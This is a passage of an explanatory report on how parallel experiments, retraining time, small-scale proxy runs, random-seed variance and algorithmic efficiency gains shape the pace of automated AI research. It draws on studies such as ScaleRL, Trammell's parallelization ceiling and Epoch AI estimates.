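A team can get ten results a week by running ten week-long experiments in parallel or ten shorter ones in sequence. When experiments run in sequence, each result can shape the next experiment, but a team running them in parallel has to choose all ten before seeing any results. Faster runs and parallel runs therefore speed up research in different ways.

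### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a training method fails once some setting exceeds a threshold, and the threshold lies in one of 1,000 intervals. One run at the boundary between two intervals shows whether the threshold is higher or lower. A researcher who does one run at a time can test the middle, discard half the range and repeat. With nine runs at once, the researcher can split the range into ten parts in each round. In general, k runs per round require

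rounds = log(1,000) / log(k + 1), rounded up

| Runs at once | Rounds | Total runs | Time with one-day runs | Time with one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 days | 10 hours |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 1 day | 1 hour |

Suppose a search takes ten one-day runs in sequence. Running everything in parallel cuts the time from ten days to one but requires 999 runs. Shortening each run from a day to an hour cuts the time to ten hours, 24 times as fast as the original search, with no extra runs.

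Tuning a single setting often resembles this search, because each result narrows down where to look next. Testing ten unrelated ideas, however, takes ten runs in any order, so doing them in parallel wastes none. At the other extreme, researchers may not know what to test until they see a result. Rudin and colleagues could add a penalty for dragging a leg only after seeing a robot drag one.

The comparison also changes when chance can reverse the outcome of a run, because one wrong result early in the search sends every later run to the wrong half of the range. The researcher then has to repeat runs, and the repeats can run in parallel.

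### What parallel runs gained in practice

In a 2026 test by SkyPilot, which makes software for launching jobs on GPU clusters, the coding agent Claude Code tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. Each experiment was a five-minute training run. The agent ran about 90 experiments an hour with 16 GPUs, compared with about ten with one. It got about 700 valid results in eight hours. SkyPilot estimates that a single GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same score.

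That ninefold speedup is probably too high. At ten experiments an hour, 72 hours is about the time needed to run the same 700 experiments in sequence, but an agent that saw each result before choosing the next experiment might have needed fewer. Parallel runs did help this agent notice a trend, though. It tried six model widths at once and found that a much wider model worked best, whereas an agent testing one width at a time might have given up after the first small change. The agent still had to do some of the work in order, since it could tune the wider model only after discovering it.

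In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 30 past data-science competitions and ranked their solutions against the human entries. Agents using eight GPUs for 3 hours reached the 60th percentile on average, and agents using one GPU for 24 hours reached the 57th. The difference is within the margin of error, so the parallel agents got about the same result from the same GPU-hours in an eighth of the time.

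This worked because the agents could build on one another's solutions. After 72 hours, eight GPUs reached the 76th percentile with sharing but only the 65th without it, about the same as one GPU (64th). More GPUs also helped less and less. At 24 hours, four GPUs scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8.

### Doing the same work twice

Economists have long allowed for researchers getting in one another's way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which

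pace of progress is proportional to (number of researchers)^λ

The exponent λ captures the "stepping-on-toes effect", the loss from duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress ten times as fast. The model accounts separately for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances.

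The value of λ for AI research is very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and gets 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Duplicated work alone should keep λ below 1. The estimate may be high because computing power grew over the same years, which Chan and colleagues warn could inflate estimates of what additional research achieves.

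AI agents do duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that, of four agents working on the same software and sharing notes, two built the same two features within 13 minutes. The first overlap arose before either agent could see the other's attempt. The second happened even though one agent had claimed the task, because the other could have learned of the claim only by rereading the right note.

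### Trammell's ceiling

In Jones's formula, each extra researcher helps less than the last, but enough of them can still produce any pace of progress. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

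Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers and recombining the results. The useful research effort is then

the smaller of (effort available) and (effort that current tools can use at once)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and current tools can make use of at most 100 researchers. Then 100 researchers make progress ten times as fast as one. With diminishing returns but no ceiling on useful researchers, 10,000 would make progress 100 times as fast as one, but with the ceiling they are no faster than 100. If better tools raised the ceiling to 400, the 10,000 researchers would make progress 20 times as fast as one.

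Small experiments can't easily distinguish the two cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues closely fitted a formula to results from one to eight agents. But they chose a formula in which enough agents achieve a perfect score in an arbitrarily short time, and Trammell rejects that kind of extrapolation.

One source of the ceiling is *serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For a series of training experiments, the minimum time is roughly

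rounds of experiments × updates per run × time per update

If a project needs ten rounds of 10,000 updates, and each update takes one second, the training takes at least 28 hours. Extra GPUs can run more experiments in each round, but beyond the critical batch size they hardly reduce the number of updates.

The other source is coordination. Having many researchers helps only if they try different things, learn from one another's results and combine what works. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. This could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so a thousand copies may have far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

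The ceiling matters most if AI takes over all AI research, because the number of AI researchers could then grow very quickly. What follows depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual models still apply, and any explosive growth they predict can go ahead.
- If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the research is improving, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
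- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Trammell leaves open which case applies. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept pace, and notes that AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter, which the limit on numbers does not prevent.

### The time needed to retrain a model

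AI systems that do research benefit from a new training method only after a developer has used it to train them. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, concludes that this need for retraining would probably slow an acceleration in AI progress driven by better software alone, without stopping it.

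Its first estimate assumes that software efficiency must double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, the training run must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this with one more doubling if they use it to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

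Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. They start when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until capabilities in the model become infinite, though real systems would reach some other limit first:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
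|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are longer partly because training runs are still long when the model starts, whereas in the 20% estimate developers have been shortening them all along. Compute also explains part of the difference, because the versions with retraining use half of it for training and only half for research. Both estimates assume that developers can turn compute savings into shorter runs. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if training needs too many updates in sequence.

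Ord calls the time for one full round of improvement the *generation time*, and thinks it is unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. If it could not fall below a month, at most twelve generations would fit into a year. Such a limit would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but progress could still be extremely fast. If each of the twelve generations doubled some measure of capability, that measure would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

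In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that there is a lack of direct evidence about how far time-intensive steps could hold back AI progress. They consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most important of these steps. Developers can avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving an existing model, or use more efficient training to reach the same level sooner, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report information that would help settle the question.

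### Ways to shorten the chain

Faster chips reduce the time per update, which is why Trammell distinguishes them from additional chips. Better simulators reduce the number of steps that must happen in real time. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once, as GPU simulators already do for walking robots.

Physical tests can also run in parallel. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents that each control their own robot, test different training recipes and copy what works for other agents. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a recipe with a high success rate. This approach needs a robot for every test but does not rely on an accurate simulator.

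Researchers can also reduce the updates per run by stopping some runs early. Suppose a team trains 16 versions of a model for a day on one GPU each. If it stops the worst 12 after six hours, it uses 168 GPU-hours instead of 384. The team still waits a full day for the winner, unless six hours is enough to choose one.

Stopping early can also lead to choosing the wrong version. In SkyPilot's test, the faster of two GPU types completed about 9% more updates in five minutes. One learning-rate setting sometimes won on the slower GPUs but consistently lost on the faster ones. The agent therefore used the slower GPUs to screen ideas and the faster ones to check the best of them.

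Better coordination raises the number of experiments a team can usefully run at once. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave AI research agents specialized roles as well as shared results, and the GPU programs they wrote ran with 1.3–33.9% less delay than those from agents that only shared results. Agents also need to be able to manage parallel work. When *ResearchGym* (2026) let agents launch several training jobs at once, they spent their time fixing coordination failures and did worse than agents working sequentially. On one reinforcement-learning task, an agent launched three jobs, got no output from their logs and scored zero.

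### Adding agents to a single task

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limits of working in parallel. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Every group would have the same amount of time, which would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over a long project. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether that size changes.

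In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with up to 100 agents. The agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU programs and formal mathematical proofs. When they worked independently, the best of 50 agents achieved 81–100% of the improvement that the best of 100 did. Additional attempts help less and less even if none duplicates another. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

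Agents that shared a forum did better, up to a certain team size. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8–30%. Agents in a team tend to copy its best solution, which spreads good ideas but leaves fewer of them exploring alternatives.

The drop after 64 agents is not strong evidence of a fixed ceiling. Wang and colleagues ran each large team only one to five times, and the forum index in those teams listed only the newest and unread posts. A better forum might have moved the peak, and the second half of Trammell's experiment would test this. The way a team was organized did affect its scores. On the three tasks reported, teams did worse than independent agents when one agent assigned all the work and the others could share findings only through that agent.

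Adding a second agent helped more than adding time on the one task where Wang and colleagues compared them. Doubling a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours raised it by 5.4 points at the same cost. The single agent may have run out of ideas, so more time for sequential experiments helps only if the agent can learn from them.

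The gains also depend on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three tasks but did no better on a small language-model training task much like the one Trammell suggests. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to recreate a document converter. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, while 128 agents reached 51% and 1,024 reached 55%. Agents can build many parts of a document converter separately, but changes to a training program often affect one another, so agents have to test them together.

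## Whether small, fast experiments predict results at full scale

Researchers who shrink an experiment to save time need the method that performs best in the small run to perform best in the large one too. Small runs often predict the results of larger ones, especially when researchers use the shape of the learning curve as well as the final score. But most successful predictions for language models are for runs with only a few times as much compute as the runs they were based on, and the best method for a small model is not always the best for a large one.

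### How an early leader can lose

Much of the evidence comes from the ScaleRL study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025. They trained language models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of correct solutions to problems kept out of training. As compute grew, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

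R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, since the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid. The exponent B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that midpoint. A method with a low C_mid gets near its ceiling with little compute, but that ceiling may be low.

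Two hypothetical methods both start at 20% and have a B of 2. The quick one has a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 50%, while the slow one has a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 60%.

| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 40% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

A team that stops at 4,000 GPU-hours and compares scores will choose the quick method, which is then eight points ahead. The slow method overtakes it at about 6,600 GPU-hours and finishes ten points ahead. But the slow method is already improving faster before the team stops, gaining twelve points between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours while the quick one gains only four. Researchers can fit the formula to these early scores to estimate both ceilings without training either method to the end.

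### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments of three sizes, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They first screened single changes to a baseline method in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL and tested variants of it, each with one component returned to its old version, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran the complete recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. Each run used 80 GPUs, so the three sizes took about two days, eight days and seven weeks.

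In the 16,000-GPU-hour runs, the second half closely followed the curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours. For the longest run, a fit to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off at about 65%. For Scout, a much larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours. The choice of formula mattered, because a power law, the usual curve for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the first half of the longest run.

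Predicting the rest of a run in this way can save half to two-thirds of its compute, but it does not turn a large experiment into one that takes minutes. Even a screening run used about 10,000 times as many GPU-hours as training Rudin and colleagues' walking robot.

A short run can also end before a method fails. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model with DeepSeek's recipe, it became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison at 4,000 would have missed the problem. They link such failures to solutions being cut off by the length limit. Once 10–15% of solutions were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover by itself, so researchers can watch this share for an early warning.

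### Higher ceilings and faster climbs

Some choices changed the ceiling in the screening runs. The program that generates solutions and the one that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the importance weights. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this error and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two newer loss functions, the formulas that turn advantages into parameter changes, also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages or average the loss over solutions, mainly affected how much compute the model needed to approach its ceiling.

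These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than two percentage points, which was their margin of error. This was true even of the precision fix, which had added nine points in the screening runs. They kept the fix because it made training more robust, and it still helped on Scout. A screening run can thus show the correct direction of an effect but give a badly wrong estimate of its size, even for the same model.

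The paper also compares PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generators partway through an answer, with the older method of alternating between generation and training. PipelineRL approached its performance ceiling with much less compute, mainly because GPUs spent less time idle. The paper is inconsistent about whether PipelineRL also raises the ceiling. The main text describes the two methods' ceilings as similar, with PipelineRL's slightly higher, while an appendix lists PipelineRL among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

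Batch size and answer length produced the pattern from the invented example:

| Set-up | Compute for half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 solutions per batch, up to about 14,000 tokens each) | 2,542 GPU-hours | 61.0% |
| 2,048 solutions per batch | 10,909 GPU-hours | 64.5% |
| Solutions of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 GPU-hours | 64.5% |

Both changes slowed early progress but raised the final score. Khatri and colleagues had chosen the shorter answers to get results sooner, but this also lowered the highest score that training could reach. The curve still predicted the run with longer answers well. But the team tested individual design choices mainly with short answers, so some of those choices could rank differently with long ones.

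Smaller batches were also misleading because scores on separate tests such as the AIME stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. A team that tracked only the pass rate would have missed the plateau in test scores.

### How far ahead the curves can predict

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a harder test that included skills the training did not target. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute. Scores on mathematics stayed close to the predictions, but scores on programming and planning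 varied more.

They also tried a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the scores from the first 200 updates almost equally well, but their predictions then diverged. The model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while the other model levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. A close fit to the early scores therefore did not show which formula would better predict the later ones.

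The estimated ceilings were even less certain. For the model trained on both subjects, the fitted ceiling on a programming test was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in updates. They warn against reading such values as limits on long-run performance.

A run's ceiling is hard to estimate until progress begins to slow. The invented slow method has made only half its gain at 4,000 GPU-hours, so if its scores were noisy, many different ceilings would fit them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had enough data to fit the full S-shaped curve only for its smallest model, with 20 million parameters, and used the simpler formula for the rest. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses fitted ceilings as an extra measure but still relies on long runs. Unstable runs may not fit the curve at all, and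 for those *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the highest score observed.

Predictions over a longer range have worked in video games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. They fitted their performance formulas to runs of up to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times as many. They compared pairs of agents by counting which one scored higher on each of the same set of game levels, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at 10 times the compute and 11 points at 100 times.

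Predictions of the average game score were much worse, because points in a game do not rise steadily with skill. So a small experiment may seem uninformative only because researchers chose a poor measure. At 100 times the compute, Zheng and colleagues trained only the set-up their formulas recommended, so they showed that they could roughly predict its performance, but not that another set-up would have done worse.

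In Craftax, the best network size also depended on the compute budget. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. At the middle budget, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fights with enemies outside it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that swapping one skill for another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. A team that tested only one of these budgets could have concluded that either size was better, depending on which budget it chose.

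### When a small model stands in for a large one

Using a smaller model also shortens an experiment. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five combinations of training settings on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rankings on the two models had a correlation of 0.90, which means that only one neighbouring pair of combinations swapped places. However, high learning rates that worked well on the small model could make the large one overfit, or adapt too closely to its training problems.

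*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work out how to divide a training budget, for instance between more kinds of environment and more tasks. It then applied the result to a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest budget in the earlier tests. The recommended division beat the alternatives by 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points.

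A more worrying case comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which compared ways of improving a language model after pre-training. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, was the worst of five main methods on a school mathematics test when the model had 1.5 billion parameters, but the best of the five tested at 7 billion, scoring 85.8%. Plain imitation of correct solutions fell from second place to last, scoring 76.4% at the larger size.

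Much of this reversal may come from the scoring. The strict scoring accepted only answers in the expected format, which favoured SimPO at the larger size. Under the more flexible scoring, the gap nearly disappears, with SimPO at about 80.9% and imitation at about 80.3% in Li's figures. Li also used a less resource-intensive training technique for the largest model, although this appeared to make little difference in a check at 3 billion parameters. The comparison at 7 billion parameters leaves out the best method at 1.5 billion, a form of reinforcement learning. The study is a good reason to check small-model rankings at larger sizes, but it is weak evidence that they usually reverse.

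Researchers can sometimes make small experiments more predictive. In pre-training, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) raised the correlation between small models' and large models' dataset rankings from below 0.75 to above 0.92 by lowering the small models' learning rates.

Findings can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. When Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same mathematics training, the score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9% to 22.7% for Alibaba's Qwen and rose from 43.3% to 52.6% for Google's Gemma. Side effects found in one small model may therefore be mostly specific to that model.

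### Chance and repeated runs

Even at the right scale, a single run can make the worse method look better by luck. Training involves many random choices, such as the order of the problems and the actions the policy tries. A number called the *random seed* determines these choices, and runs with different seeds can end with quite different scores.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how researchers came to take variation between runs seriously. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that runs with identical settings but different random seeds could produce learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that in Atari comparisons with five runs per game, comparing average scores alone would make a useless change look helpful about half the time. When they accounted for uncertainty, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed.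 They proposed reporting uncertainty ranges and the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the runs.

Researchers now repeat runs more often when each run takes little compute. Zheng and colleagues used 5 to 10 seeds per set-up and reported interquartile means. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a simulator for safe reinforcement learning, could not establish how its methods ranked with three seeds. The simulator was fast enough to run 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The uncertainty range averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The main results use ten seeds, but the range was still about 30% on the hardest tasks.

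Three seeds are common with language models. Khatri and colleagues trained the finished ScaleRL recipe three times to estimate the margin of error for all their comparisons. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used three seeds per setting to train models to write programs. The standard deviation across seeds was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. If a small model's results have twice the standard deviation, researchers need four times as many runs for the same precision, which offsets part of the compute saved by using the smaller model.

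Three seeds are too few to establish a small gain when runs vary a lot. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, detecting a five-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, a three-point gain about 44, and a two-point gain almost 100. Sixteen of Seo and colleagues' 15-minute humanoid runs take four hours on one GPU, but sixteen runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each would take 256,000 GPU-hours, more than half the compute for the whole ScaleRL study.

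Runs with different seeds also have to actually differ. Li found that an error in the training software had made some of them identical, so the results looked perfectly reliable. After Li fixed the error, the standard deviation reached two percentage points in one case.

Fast experiments also make it easier to mistake luck for progress. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and a team tests 100 useless changes once each, the best will look about 2.5 points better than the baseline's true score. Repeating the most promising runs with new seeds would usually expose the mistake. A team that uses a sixteenfold speedup to run 16 seeds one after another waits as long as it used to wait for one run, but gets a much more reliable answer.

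### From a simulator to a real robot

Fast robotics experiments may also run in a simulator, which leaves out some physics and gets some of it wrong. A policy can then earn a high reward by relying on something that is not true of the real robot. Running more seeds or training longer in the same simulator does not reveal this error, and a curve fitted to simulated scores predicts only later simulated scores.

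Researchers therefore usually go through several rounds, as Seo and colleagues describe. They train a policy, try it on the robot, look for a mismatch such as an inaccurate sensor, correct the simulator and train again. Domain randomization can reduce the number of rounds by making the policy depend less on the simulator's exact physics. For their walking humanoids, Seo and colleagues randomized friction, mass, joint response and the delay before a command takes effect. They also trained on a mix of flat and rough ground, which made the real robots walk more steadily.

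Randomization also slows training, so some of the speed gained is again given up for reliability. How much to randomize is a matter of judgement. BeyondMimic, an earlier method for imitating human movements, kept randomization to a minimum, but Seo and colleagues found that adding more made the real robot's behaviour more stable. Their real G1 robot danced and lifted a box, which shows that quickly trained policies can work on hardware.

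A policy's successful transfer from simulation to a real robot does not show that a comparison between algorithms would transfer too. Seo and colleagues compared FastSAC, FastTD3 and PPO by their rewards in simulation, where FastSAC and FastTD3 generally learned faster than PPO. They did not measure whether the three rank the same way on a real robot. A team choosing an algorithm for its hardware performance would still have to test the candidates on hardware.

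## How fast algorithms and hardware are becoming more efficient

Experiments also get cheaper because the field keeps improving its methods and chips. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of ability falls each year by an estimated factor of about 3 to 60. The estimates vary widely because researchers have little data and measure different things. Some of the gain may also appear only in very large training runs, or come from better data instead of better algorithms. The computation that AI chips deliver per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

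### Effective compute

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed capability, whether it comes from better methods or better data. If a model needed 10^24 arithmetic operations to reach a certain score in 2024, and developers could reach the same score with a third as many a year later, algorithmic progress was threefold. Forecasters combine this with the growth in hardware:

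effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations in 2025 would produce as good a model as a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations using 2024 methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued that a model of AI progress should include both factors, because they multiply and neither is negligible.

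Multiplying hardware gains by algorithmic gains can count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, this falls to 40% because the larger cluster has trouble moving data between them. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. But a forecaster who assumed the new chips would run at 60% has already counted that gain.

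Matching an old capability with less compute is also different from building a model better than any before it. In *distillation*, for instance, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute that had gone into BERT. But somebody had to train BERT first, and distillation does not show how to train a better model with the compute that went into BERT.

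### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of capability and find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how fast the required compute falls.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the rate of catch-up algorithmic progress at several levels of an index of benchmark scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median estimate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level was about 60-fold. Scher expected 20-fold progress the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

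Each line is based on only a few models, so a single model can distort it. Anson Ho points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 244-million-fold in a year. The difference is probably due more to how the two companies trained their models than to a month of progress.

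### Fitting a formula to many models

Other researchers fit a formula that relates capability to compute and time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

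To estimate k, the team needed models that differed in compute but not in method. It had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k is in the exponent, so small errors in it can change the result a lot. Estimating k from only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall per year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall.

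The figure that forecasters quote most also comes from a statistical model, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). According to the summary in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year.

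The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But those with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and the formula cannot easily separate the effects of the two on their models. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Anson Ho accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

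### The cost of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running AI models, rather than training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

Part of this fall came from competition. To exclude that part, the team looked at models that any company can download and rent out, whose prices should stay close to cost. After the team also adjusted for falling hardware prices, a fall of about threefold a year remained. It attributes this to better algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that distillation explains most of the remaining fall, because small models improve whenever developers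 have a better large model to copy.

Cheaper generation matters for reinforcement learning because generating answers usually takes most of each training round. But the newest models are larger and write longer answers, and the price of running them on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Rollouts therefore got cheaper for a team that kept using a model of fixed ability, but probably not for one that always trained the best model available.

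### Why the estimates disagree

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho added that the guess might change from one day to the next. The main estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
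| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, by formula | Mostly pre-training | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, by lines | Mostly pre-training | About 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model, 2024–2025 | About 3-fold, without hardware and competition |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |

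The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. The 2024 study leaves out *post-training*, the stages after pre-training, where reinforcement learning takes place. Scher's figures include post-training gains and models distilled from better ones, while the formula in the Rosetta Stone paper excludes models known to be distilled. The choice of method also affects the estimate, as the Rosetta Stone paper's two results show.

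The rate of decline also depends on the level of capability. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of scoring in the highest range on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which developers increasingly train their models to do well on. If the gains do not carry over fully to other work, the estimates are too high.

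Comparisons over many years make the highest rates of progress hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would mean a nearly millionfold gain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open training program, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper.

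*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides the 600-fold gain into 6-fold from hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from code tuned to the machine. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, and progress may have been faster for large models.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

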